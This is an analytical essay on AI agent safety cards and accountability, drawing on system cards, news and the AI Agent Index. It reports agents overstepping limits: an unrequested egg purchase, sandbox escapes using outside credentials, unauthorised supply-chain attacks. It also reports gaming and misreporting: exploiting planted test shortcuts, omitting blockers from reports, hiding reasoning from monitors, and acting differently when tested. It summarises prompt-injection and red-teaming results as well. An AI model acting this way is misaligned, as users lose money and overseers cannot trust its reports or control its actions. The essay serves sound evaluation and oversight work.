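# Safety cards for AI agents and the accountability behind them

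## What a safety card is and what accountability requires

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan and take actions through tools, such as browsing the web, running code or buying things. Many companies that release agents also publish a document describing the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. They mostly call it a system card or a model card. "Safety card" is a convenient name for both and has no standard definition. Accountability is separate from the card and concerns who can make the company answer for what the agent does, and what happens if its answer is inadequate.

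### An agent buys eggs

In January 2025 OpenAI released a research preview of Operator, an agent that works a web browser by reading screenshots and moving a cursor. About two weeks later a Washington Post columnist asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs for delivery. The columnist logged Operator in to some grocery services, without thinking of the credit cards saved there, then walked away. According to the column, as reprinted in the NZ Herald, the columnist next learned from a credit card app that Operator had bought a dozen eggs on Instacart, which nobody had asked it to do. The eggs cost $13.19, and a tip and fees brought the bill to $31.43, the figure in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. Operator had already found eggs for $5.99 on another site, though with a $20 minimum order.

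A user who had first read OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) would have known that this could happen. OpenAI had tested a version without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, and the model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to undo within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. OpenAI's main remedy was to have the agent stop and ask the user before doing anything that affects the outside world. On 607 test tasks in 20 categories of risky action, the finished model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have.

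So the egg purchase fell roughly within the error rate that OpenAI had published, though 92% is an average and the card has no separate figure for purchases. OpenAI did not break a promise either. It wrote in the card only that "we aim to" have the model ask, and in the launch announcement, which Futurism quoted, that Operator "should ask for approval" before submitting an order. As far as anyone can tell, the card was accurate, but it did not help the person who ended up with the eggs.

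It is much less clear who has to answer to that person. OpenAI told the columnist that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that stricter confirmation was coming. But the card offers users no complaints procedure or refund. The only rules in it that carry penalties apply to users, who must follow OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI plans to act against those who break them.

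American payment law gives the user limited help. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a legal briefing, sets out the position. For electronic transfers from a bank account, the law presumes that a consumer who hands over login credentials has authorised what follows, even if the agent oversteps. Credit card rules leave a little more room, because the buyer can dispute goods that the buyer did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant takes the loss. Between the user and the company that provides the agent, the briefing finds no settled answer. Some companies have written their own. Target treats whatever its Gemini-powered shopping agent buys as the customer's own purchase, as Thubron, in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*, reported, though its normal returns policy still applies. American Express is the only credit card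 provider that protects customers against an agent's wrong purchases, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*

Downes explains in *I'm a consumer rights expert* that the British regulator holds a retailer responsible for its own AI agent, even if another firm designed it. Downes finds the position less clear for a general platform, such as ChatGPT, that points a shopper to a fraudulent seller. Wherever a dispute takes place, the merchant can plausibly say that it trusted a valid order, the platform that its agent stayed within its settings, and the user that they never wanted the item. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* predicts that the loss will often fall on whoever has the weakest records.

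### From model cards to agent cards

A model on its own only produces outputs. The software around it, which engineers call the scaffold, turns it into an agent. The scaffold consists of the model's tools, memory, permissions and standing instructions. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the common comparison of the model to an engine and the whole system to a car.

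Anyone reading a test result needs to know whether a safeguard is in the model or the scaffold. Operator relied on the model to ask the user before a purchase, and the model sometimes failed to do so. Its "watch mode", which paused the agent on sensitive sites when the user looked elsewhere, was part of the scaffold. By November 2026 OpenAI had moved the check on purchases into payment software. With ChatGPT Wallet, the user approves each purchase by the company's newer agents, called Dots, with a face or fingerprint scan, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). This requirement may be loosened, as Perez reported in *ChatGPT’s new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you* that OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance, within spending limits.

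Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the first of these documents, the model card, in 2018 and published the paper at a conference in 2019. A model card is a short text that accompanies a trained model and describes its intended use, measured performance and known limits, mainly for other developers. Meta then argued for documents about whole systems, because it believed that risk arises somewhere between the data, the model and the product. It published 22 "system cards" to explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same name for long technical reports on their most capable models, which include results from dangerous-capability tests and attacks by hired testers.

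Operator's card was among the first for an agent. When OpenAI changed the model inside Operator in May 2025, it issued an addendum (OpenAI, 2025). In July it published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) for a successor with a browser, a terminal for running code and access to users' files. In that card, the overall confirmation rate is 91%, which OpenAI considers an underestimate. The rate is 100% for financial transactions, a category that would include the egg purchase six months earlier.

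A card can be called agent-specific if its developer tested the agent as deployed, including its scaffold. Even these two cards only partly meet that standard. The July card reports results on prompt injection, an attack in which text the agent reads, such as a web page, contains the attacker's instructions. OpenAI notes that these results cover only the model's behaviour, not the other defences. It also warns that a different scaffold could bring out behaviour that its capability tests missed.

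Safety cards still have no standard name. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists model cards, system cards and addenda side by side, and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose. Sidhpurwala and colleagues complain that buyers cannot easily compare products without a standard format. Two other kinds of card are easy to confuse with these. The "Agent Card" in A2A, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 so that agents can work together, is a machine-readable file that lists an agent's abilities and address for other agents. Mavračić classes model and system cards as descriptive, so his *Policy Cards* (2025) proposes a file of rules that an agent must obey while it runs.

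### The parts of accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch professor of public administration Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The forum is the person or body to whom the actor owes an account, such as a court, regulator, auditor or board. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted a meaning narrow enough to check against the facts, because people use "accountability" for almost anything they admire in an institution. He had European public bodies in mind, but the definition can be applied to companies with little difficulty.

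A safety card identifies one actor and gives some explanation of its conduct. OpenAI calls its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) "a detailed report of the work we did", which included testing, finding problems, adding safeguards and deciding to release. This explanation still falls short of what Bovens requires. Accountability in his sense looks backward, and a card published at launch cannot explain a purchase two weeks later. He also excludes information that an actor gives to the public at large and is free to select, because an account needs an addressee and an obligation. He does accept informal and self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits, so a card is not disqualified just because no law requires it. But a voluntary audit has an auditor, while a voluntary card may have no one in that role.

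Questions, judgement and consequences have to come from someone other than the card's writer, however good the card is. Bovens puts most weight on consequences. For him, being held to account differs from merely providing information because a sanction is possible, even if no one imposes it. The sanction can be informal. Bad publicity counts, as does a finding that a more powerful body then enforces.

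By this test, the Washington Post columnist held OpenAI to account to a small extent. Bovens lists journalists among possible forums. The columnist asked what had happened, OpenAI admitted fault, and the verdict ran in a national newspaper. Most customers have no such access. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026) describes how an agent in Codex, OpenAI's coding app, got stuck in a loop and ran up almost $500 in charges. He blames himself for the bill because he had set no spending limit. OpenAI's customer service chatbot handled his refund request. He got no money back and reached no human until he contacted the public relations department, which he knew to do because he is the technology editor of Semafor. These two stories prove little about how OpenAI treats complaints in general, but they show the difference between a company explaining itself and a particular customer being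 able to question it.

Accountability is also difficult when many people contribute to an outcome, because an outsider struggles to tell which of them should answer for it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and he had committees and ministries in mind. An agent's purchase raises the same problem. It involves a model developer, a shopping platform, a payment firm and a user who typed an ambiguous request, and the card covers only the developer.

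### Seeing and governing

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) raises a broader doubt. It argues that calls for transparency assume that observing a system yields knowledge of it, and that this knowledge brings the power to govern it. The paper lists ten ways these assumptions fail, several of which apply directly to safety cards. Disclosure achieves nothing against an organisation that is not vulnerable to exposure. It can also hide an important fact among many unimportant ones. And it relies on individuals to find the information, interpret it and have some means of acting on it. A shopper would have had to find a 16-page PDF, learn what "recall" means and conclude that they should first remove their credit card from their Instacart account.

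More fundamentally, they argue that it is often better to look across a system, at the people and other systems it connects to, than inside it. In the egg example, the model's tendency to skip a confirmation led to a $31 charge only because a grocery account had a saved card and the user had left the room.

The objection shows that publishing a card is not enough, but it does not show that forums would do as well without cards. A forum with no information cannot judge anything. Bovens says that transparency is not enough for accountability but calls it a very important prerequisite. Ananny and Crawford grant that seeing how a system works can prompt further investigation. Because OpenAI had said publicly that Operator should ask before it buys, the columnist could describe the purchase as the failure of a safeguard rather than just odd behavior by a computer. Specialists read cards too. In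 the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, outside researchers list the system card as a main piece of documentation.

### From test to consequence

A safety card makes a difference only if five steps happen in order: someone tests the agent, a claim is published, someone reads it, someone responds, and a consequence follows. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed.

For a safety card to hold a developer accountable, the developer first has to run a test that finds the problem, which is getting harder. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The developer then has to publish a claim based on the result, and it chooses which results to include and in how much detail. The claim also needs a reader who can use it.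 *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) points out that a benchmark score may help a researcher or a customer but mean very little to an investor or a policymaker, who have different decisions to make. The reader then has to respond, for example by refusing to connect a bank account or by sending the developer questions. Finally, the response has to leave the developer worse off or change what it does.

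These links need not all run through the card. The columnist learned of the missing confirmation from a phone alert and cited none of the card's figures. After a complaint, OpenAI promised stricter checks, which was a response and a mild consequence. OpenAI's public statements about confirmation contributed to that outcome, but the 92% figure played no visible part.

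## What an agent safety card contains

OpenAI's 2025 card for ChatGPT agent and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model inside the company's Dots, came out just over a year apart and have much the same structure. Each describes the system, reports how it handled harmful requests, attacks and the user's own wishes, and then turns to dangerous capabilities and safeguards. But the later card has 99 figures and long sections on three subjects that had no sections of their own in the 2025 card: deception, the model's awareness of how people grade it, and how much people can still learn by reading its reasoning.

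OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety cards still mainly cover models. The closest equivalent to a current agent-specific card is an appendix OpenAI added on 29 September 2026, after testing Dots in their own scaffold. OpenAI has since published a card for its newer GPT-6.2 models, and Anthropic has published one for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Sidhpurwala and colleagues, Google splits its safety information between model cards for its Gemini models and separate safety documents for developers.

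### What the agent may do

In July 2025, OpenAI placed fairly tight limits on ChatGPT agent. The terminal could fetch only images and certain datasets from the internet. The agent had no memory of past chats, so an attacker could not trick it into revealing them. It was also blocked from some websites. The descriptions of these limits include no numbers, and the main risk for a reader is that they go out of date, since OpenAI wrote that it might revisit the terminal limits, the memory setting and watch mode.

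A dot has much more autonomy. OpenAI says it has its own cloud computer and browser, follows up by email, text message and Slack, and often hands work to subagents. A time budget guides how long it works.

Permissions can also differ between two products built on the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as the version for everyone, with strong safeguards, and Mythos as the version for approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), requests that Fable's filters block go to an older model, either Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. The 5.2 results therefore do not describe the model that answers a blocked request.

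### Refusing harmful tasks

To test refusals, a developer sends the model requests that its policies forbid, and another language model usually grades the answers. ChatGPT agent got a perfect score in six of eight categories on OpenAI's standard set. OpenAI concluded that the test had become too easy to be useful and said that it would soon stop publishing the results. On a harder set of longer conversations, the share of the agent's answers that were safe ranged from 80.3% for threatening harassment to 98.9% for extremism.

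The results for agent tasks were more informative. ChatGPT agent refused 97% of forbidden financial tasks such as gambling, but only 89% of high-stakes ones such as account transfers. Operator, the agent it replaced, had refused 98% of the high-stakes tasks when running on the o3 model. ChatGPT agent also passed all ten of OpenAI's manual tests, in which it should have refused to make decisions about housing, jobs or credit from highly sensitive personal data. That proves little, because an agent that failed one time in four would still pass ten such tests about 6% of the time.

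The 2026 figures can mislead in the opposite direction. OpenAI built Astra's tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and ran them without the filters used in the finished product. OpenAI therefore warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

The reasoning setting used in a test also matters. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs capability tests at the highest setting and safety tests like these at the lowest, because the lowest covers the vast majority of use. That is sensible for a chatbot, but an agent on a long job probably reasons much more, and readers can't tell from the results whether it refuses as reliably when it does.

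Anthropic reported in its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. The standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model on its website, claude.ai, made such answers less frequent. Another company that builds an agent on the model has to write its own instructions, so this improvement may not apply to its product.

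### Prompt injection

An agent that reads web pages and email takes in text from strangers, so this part of the card deserves the closest reading. OpenAI published four results for ChatGPT agent, and they vary so widely that the highest alone would have been accurate but incomplete. The agent ignored irrelevant or malicious instructions 99.5% of the time on web pages that OpenAI had generated artificially. In the visual browser, on scenarios from red-teaming (people attacking the system on purpose to test it), the figure was 95%. It fell to 78% when the attack tried to steal data already in the conversation, and to 67% when the agent would have had to fetch the data first. Operator with o3 had scored 75% on that last test.

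OpenAI has since automated the attacker with GPT-Red, a model it trained to break other models. According to OpenAI's account of the system, GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers found one in 13%. Because the result depends so much on the attacker, an injection rate means very little without a description of who or what did the attacking. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that in another trial GPT-Red attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, changing prices and cancelling other customers' orders.

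The number of attempts matters just as much. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. For a success rate p and n attempts, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An attacker can easily make many attempts, for example by emailing the same agent every day or planting the attack text on a page that thousands of agents visit.

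Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. The blog Superalign reports figures from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a computer. Without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt. The formula would then make success within 200 attempts practically certain, but the measured rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. This is probably because 17.8% is an average across scenarios, some of which are easy to attack while others resist however often the attacker tries. The formula can also underestimate the chance of success if the attacker learns from each refusal and improves later attempts.

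The published rates in the table below differ in all these respects. OpenAI added the GPT-5.6 Sol result to that model's card on 3 August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that this result is a rate across OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in ordinary use. Gray Swan is a company that tests how well AI systems resist attack.

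| System and source | Attacker | How the developer counts | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, fetching data for a thief (OpenAI) | Scenarios from red-teaming | Share of test cases | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hidden instructions (TechRepublic) | GPT-Red | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, hidden instructions (OpenAI) | GPT-Red | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, coding, tools and computer use (OpenAI) | 1,810 attacks chosen by Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
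| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards (Superalign) | Anthropic's automated tests | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% |

The two Astra rows describe the same model. At 0.21% per attempt, the formula gives about a 3% chance of success within 15 attempts, but Gray Swan's attacks did nearly three times as well. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the formula gives 44%, which is higher than Gray Swan's figure of 27.0%. The two sets of attacks were different, so neither gap is very surprising. But OpenAI had trained Astra against a GPT-Red-type automated attacker, and a model may well do better against the kind of attacker it was trained on.

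More than one developer uses Gray Swan's tests, so a buyer can also use them to compare two companies' agents if the attacks and the number of attempts match. Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark.

OpenAI reports that no attack on Dots succeeded in either of two tests. In one, it ran the agent 100 times with 500 emails each, 166 of them attacks, for a total of 16,600 attacks. In the other, GPT-Red made 2,638 attempts, repeatedly rewriting an email based on the agent's last reaction. If those attempts were independent, zero successes would rule out, with 95% confidence, a true success rate much above 0.1%. However, they came in 100 chains, each a series of revisions of one email. If each chain counts as one trial, the upper bound is closer to 3%.

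### Asking before acting

The confirmation rates in the ChatGPT agent card, including the 100% for financial transactions, don't measure how often the agent asks needlessly. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, and its user might soon approve requests without reading them.

In the Astra card, OpenAI measured whether the unwanted action happened, which is closer to what a user cares about. It tested the model in realistic email, messaging, browsing and sales applications. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task could be completed safely. Under the default confirmation policy, the rate of unauthorised transactions was 4.3%, compared with 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 4.3% is not comparable with the 100% from 2025, because OpenAI designed the newer test to provoke mistakes, so the two figures don't show that its agents have become worse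 with money.

When OpenAI ran the same test without the confirmation policy, Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions rose to 38.0% and Astra's only to 6.8%. Most of Sol's restraint therefore came from written instructions in the scaffold, while Astra relied on them less. The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

Dots have their own confirmation policy, and OpenAI reports an overall rate of 0.84% for them. This is lower than Astra's overall 3.0%, but it counts only severe misbehaviour, on a selection of harder cases. OpenAI also tested dots on consecutive jobs, in which the limits of the dot's authority often changed without anyone telling it. It flagged moderate overstepping, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, in 8.6% of runs with five jobs between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. It saw no severe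 breaches. The increase matters because people buy an always-on agent to do one job after another, and a test of single tasks would have missed it.

### Dangerous capabilities

These tests measure what the system could do for someone with harmful aims, so a higher score means more risk. The scale has changed a good deal. In January 2025 OpenAI rated Operator low for cybersecurity, for autonomy and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and medium for persuasion. Its rules then allowed public release only of models that scored medium or below after safeguards. Six months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology and chemistry. It called this a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe harm.

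By September 2026 Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity, and OpenAI still released it. The newer labels describe what the model can do, and OpenAI then adds safeguards to match, so the release is less of a reversal than it looks. OpenAI has also changed the categories, which in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion is no longer one of them.

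GPT-6.2 Astra also reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. One test used flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August 2026. The model ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In a different kind of test by the security firm Irregular, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. No model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. Irregular's result is probably more informative than the 53.5% for someone who defends a well-kept network, because the Chrome test used flaws that the software's makers already knew about.

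Scores like these can be too low, because a different scaffold might improve the agent's performance. They can also be too high if the agent can browse, because it can look up the answer to a test question instead of working it out, as OpenAI notes.

Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.2 leaves even more to judgement. Experts used the model on a scenario involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated the work would otherwise have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger thezvi quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and agrees with Anthropic that they fall short of its higher biology threshold. He also complains that Anthropic has never made clear what number would have crossed that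 threshold.

### Deception and other misbehaviour

An agent can also do things that neither its user nor an attacker wanted. To test for this, OpenAI took the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding test software. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. In a milder test, closer to office work, the models ran into a barrier such as an "access denied" error. Astra looked for a way round it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. Anthropic tests for similar behaviour with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off test environment). Most of the scenarios can't be solved from inside the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios and Mythos 5 in 39%, Help Net Security reports.

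OpenAI's card also has a page titled "Blocker Deception", about models leaving out obstacles they met when they report on their work. According to Infobae, the GPT-6.2 models do this more often than GPT-6 Astra. These omissions matter because a user who wasn't watching the agent has little except its report to go on.

In its most realistic test, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra and flagged about half as many serious cases of misbehaviour as for Sol. But it judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to put anything incriminating there. The number of flags may therefore have fallen partly because Astra's misbehaviour is harder for a grader to see. Astra's clean record on the planted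 shortcut is evidence against this explanation, but it comes from one narrow kind of task.

### Outside testers

OpenAI gives sections of the Astra card to results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. The institute found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. OpenAI begins the card with a seven-point summary, where it claims that Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. The summary omits the institute's finding, so a reader who stops there sees only the favourable claim. The claim and the finding can both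 be true, since they rest on different tests.

Outside testers see what the developer lets them see. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic brought in the British institute, Frontier Design and METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities. According to thezvi, METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released one, so the test erred on the side of caution. But some of the METR findings that thezvi quotes begin with "Anthropic reports that", so on those points METR was passing on Anthropic's own results.

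### The decision to release

The Dots appendix describes the remaining risks fairly openly. Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, retested selected scenarios and launched with some known vulnerabilities still open. It argued that attacks typically needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques across several apps, and that testers often could not repeat them. An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership made the decision.

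One part of that reasoning is questionable, because very permissive instructions are common. Plenty of people who buy an assistant to save time will tell it to stop asking permission. OpenAI did test dots that had been ordered never to ask permission, and says the new policy fixed the problems in those scenarios. It does not give a number for how difficult an attack has to be before the company will accept the risk.

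In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests in which the model went ahead without asking the user and failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", Mint reports. The decision shows that OpenAI has a standard for release, but outsiders can't tell from it how strict that standard is.

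### When the tested agent is not the one in use

A flaw in the scaffold can make an agent unsafe even when its model tests well. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation attacked ChatGPT agent in July 2025, after its release. The team found two traditional security flaws that at first seemed useless because of the product's other defences, then combined them with a hijack of the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. The injection rates in the card covered only the model, so they could not have revealed this attack.

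OpenAI addresses the problem in the Dots appendix by testing the same model in two scaffolds, Dots and its coding agent, Codex. Its filters blocked 92% of requests to develop exploits or attack systems in both scaffolds. For high-risk hacking, they blocked 87.5% in Dots and 85% in Codex. Few other such comparisons are public. A company that puts Astra into its own agent has neither scaffold, so it would have to run the tests again.

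Products also change after the card appears. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI keeps attacking and patching the agent in its Atlas browser. This makes users safer, but any rate measured at launch goes out of date. Cards change too. The Astra card's change log has six entries from its first four weeks. In one, OpenAI corrected health scores that came from a wrongly configured test. In another, it removed a chart it found confusing and explained more carefully what it had measured.

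Even so, the figures can be confusing. In the main text of the Astra card, Sol is ten times as likely as Astra to hide that its search tool is not working. In the Dots appendix, the rates are 77.8% and 1.6%, a ratio of nearly 50. OpenAI notes that it updated some of its alignment tests in between, which may explain the difference. Comparison figures for older models may also come from later versions of those models, so they may not match the figures the company published at launch.

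The effect of a developer's choice of tests and results is harder to spot than an error. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models do almost perfectly on them, which is reasonable, since a buyer learns nothing from a test that every model passes. But this also ends the record of results over time, and each new test has no earlier results for comparison. The developer chooses the replacement tests and which results to put first.

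A model may also behave well because it has detected that it is being tested. Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to the trade site Forkast. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs than its predecessor. Help Net Security reports that suspicions of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in those of any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic accepts this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi argues that a constant score is a slight decline, because he expects the tests to become more misleading with each model. That seems right for tests of deception and obedience, where a model benefits from appearing well behaved. The problem matters less for a test of whether an agent can break into Chrome, unless the model deliberately underperforms.

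### Whether the results support the conclusions

Few people check a card's conclusions against its evidence. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards* (2025) is by someone who runs a website analysing how companies test for dangerous capabilities and plan to respond to them. In July 2025, the writer knew of no other such resource.

The sharpest recent dispute concerns Mythos 5.2 and AI research. Anthropic's rules require extra precautions once its models double the pace of its overall progress in AI, and the company said in the card that it believed the model did not do this. thezvi calls that untenable. He cites a METR report, published days earlier, that estimated the speedup at 1.88 times, with a 95% range of 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 reruns of the calculation, the result was two or more.

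The objection has a weakness, which thezvi partly concedes, because METR's estimate was for a later internal model and he has to argue that the two models are close in ability. The estimate still undermines confidence that the true figure was below two. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in an updated S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The card alone would have given readers a different impression.

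Reporting standards are meant to make such disagreements easier to settle. In 2025 Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for how developers report tests of dangerous capabilities, beginning with chemistry and biology. It covers what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result affected decisions, so that an outsider can judge how rigorous the test was. According to thezvi, the Mythos 5.2 card falls short on how results affected decisions, since nobody outside Anthropic knows which biology score would have led the company to decide differently.

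Sidhpurwala and colleagues want each safety hazard in an AI system to have a public identifier, as security flaws in ordinary software already do. The card would then record which hazards the developer has fixed. This would keep the card useful after an update, but it would not help anyone judge whether a test was any good.

Developers sometimes leave out details that could help attackers. OpenAI withheld the details of successful attacks on ChatGPT agent "to avoid providing a roadmap for future attackers". For Dots, it published a summary of an internal safeguards report, leaving out whatever might help an attacker. The software flaws that GPT-6.2 Astra found during Irregular's tests are still going through responsible disclosure, which gives the software's maker time to fix them before the details are published.

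The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold the text of an attack or the location of an unrepaired flaw. It hardly justifies withholding how many times the testers tried, whether they could adapt, which safeguards were on or what result would have stopped the release, because those facts are of almost no use to an attacker. OpenAI seems to agree, since it published the number of attempts for both Dots email trials and described how the attacker worked.

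## Missing cards and divided responsibility

Most AI agents have no safety card of their own. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked at 30 prominent agents, from ChatGPT agent to the workplace tools of Salesforce and SAP, and found agent-specific cards for only four. Someone choosing among the others usually has no test results to read.

### What the index counted

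The researchers began with 95 candidates and kept those that act with little supervision, handle general tasks and work without programming. Each also had to be popular or come from a large or prominent developer. For every agent they filled in 45 fields, such as who made it, what it can do without approval and who has tested it. They used only public information available up to 31 December 2025 and ran no tests of their own. In mid-December they sent the developers a draft and gave them four weeks to correct it. Only 23% responded, and just four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

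The authors found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a press release from February 2026, gives the figure as 198, but the authors have since revised their paper. The gaps are worst in safety, where 135 of the 240 fields (eight per agent) were empty. The authors found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and nothing about testing by outsiders for 23.

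A developer may have tested its agent even if a field is empty. The authors wrote "None found" when they could find no public information, and "None" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. Developers had an easy chance to point out published results, so a developer's silence is weak evidence that it had published none, but it is no evidence about unpublished results. One of the eight safety fields is for known incidents, where a blank may mean only that there have been no public incidents.

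The count of four cards is probably too high. In one passage, the AI Agent Index names only ChatGPT agent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated card, but elsewhere it adds OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Its entry for Claude Code, the only agent with all eight safety fields filled, takes its test results from the card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5. That card has a useful section on misuse of agents, but it does not test Claude Code as people use it. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use does not appear under that name in the index's own list of 30 agents.

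However, the cards are more common where they matter most. The index classifies 13 of the agents as having frontier levels of autonomy, and all four agents with cards are among them, though four out of 13 is still poor coverage.

Enterprise agents, which companies use to automate office work, have the widest gaps, with 66% of the safety information missing, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Makers of enterprise agents tend to treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security, and many hold certificates such as SOC 2, an audit standard for how a company handles data. These certificates are useful, but they don't measure how often an agent makes mistakes such as emailing the wrong person.

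Staufer, the lead author, describes the pattern as a weaker form of "safety washing", because developers publish reassuring principles and plenty about features but little evidence on risk. This is fair for product descriptions, but the gap between capability and safety disclosure is smaller for measured results. Only nine of the 30 agents came with capability benchmark scores, and five came with internal safety results.

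### Whether disclosure is improving

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 systems available in 2024 and found public information on internal safety evaluations for five of them and on external ones for six. The next edition also found internal results for five agents, but the share rose from 7.5% to 17% because that edition covered fewer than half as many systems.

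The two editions also chose their agents differently. The 2024 index included 18 academic projects. For 2025 the authors wanted to study fewer agents in more depth and required a sign of real-world impact. That requirement favours large companies, which had already done most of the safety reporting in 2024. The authors also kept only nine of the old fields unchanged. Both editions show that safety information is scarce, but they can't show whether it is becoming less scarce.

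Casper and colleagues also declined to score developers, partly because a company could game the index with brief, selective disclosures. That worry is reasonable, since a filled field in the 2025 edition averages 14 words and a company can fill one without disclosing much.

Neither edition covers 2026, when OpenAI published its test results for Dots. Later evidence covers narrower or related subjects. *AGENT-O* (2026), a study of publications about healthcare agents, describes a similar imbalance, in which authors usually report their evaluations more fully than safety, human review or what happens when the agent fails. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that model developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025.

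### Late and absent cards at large developers

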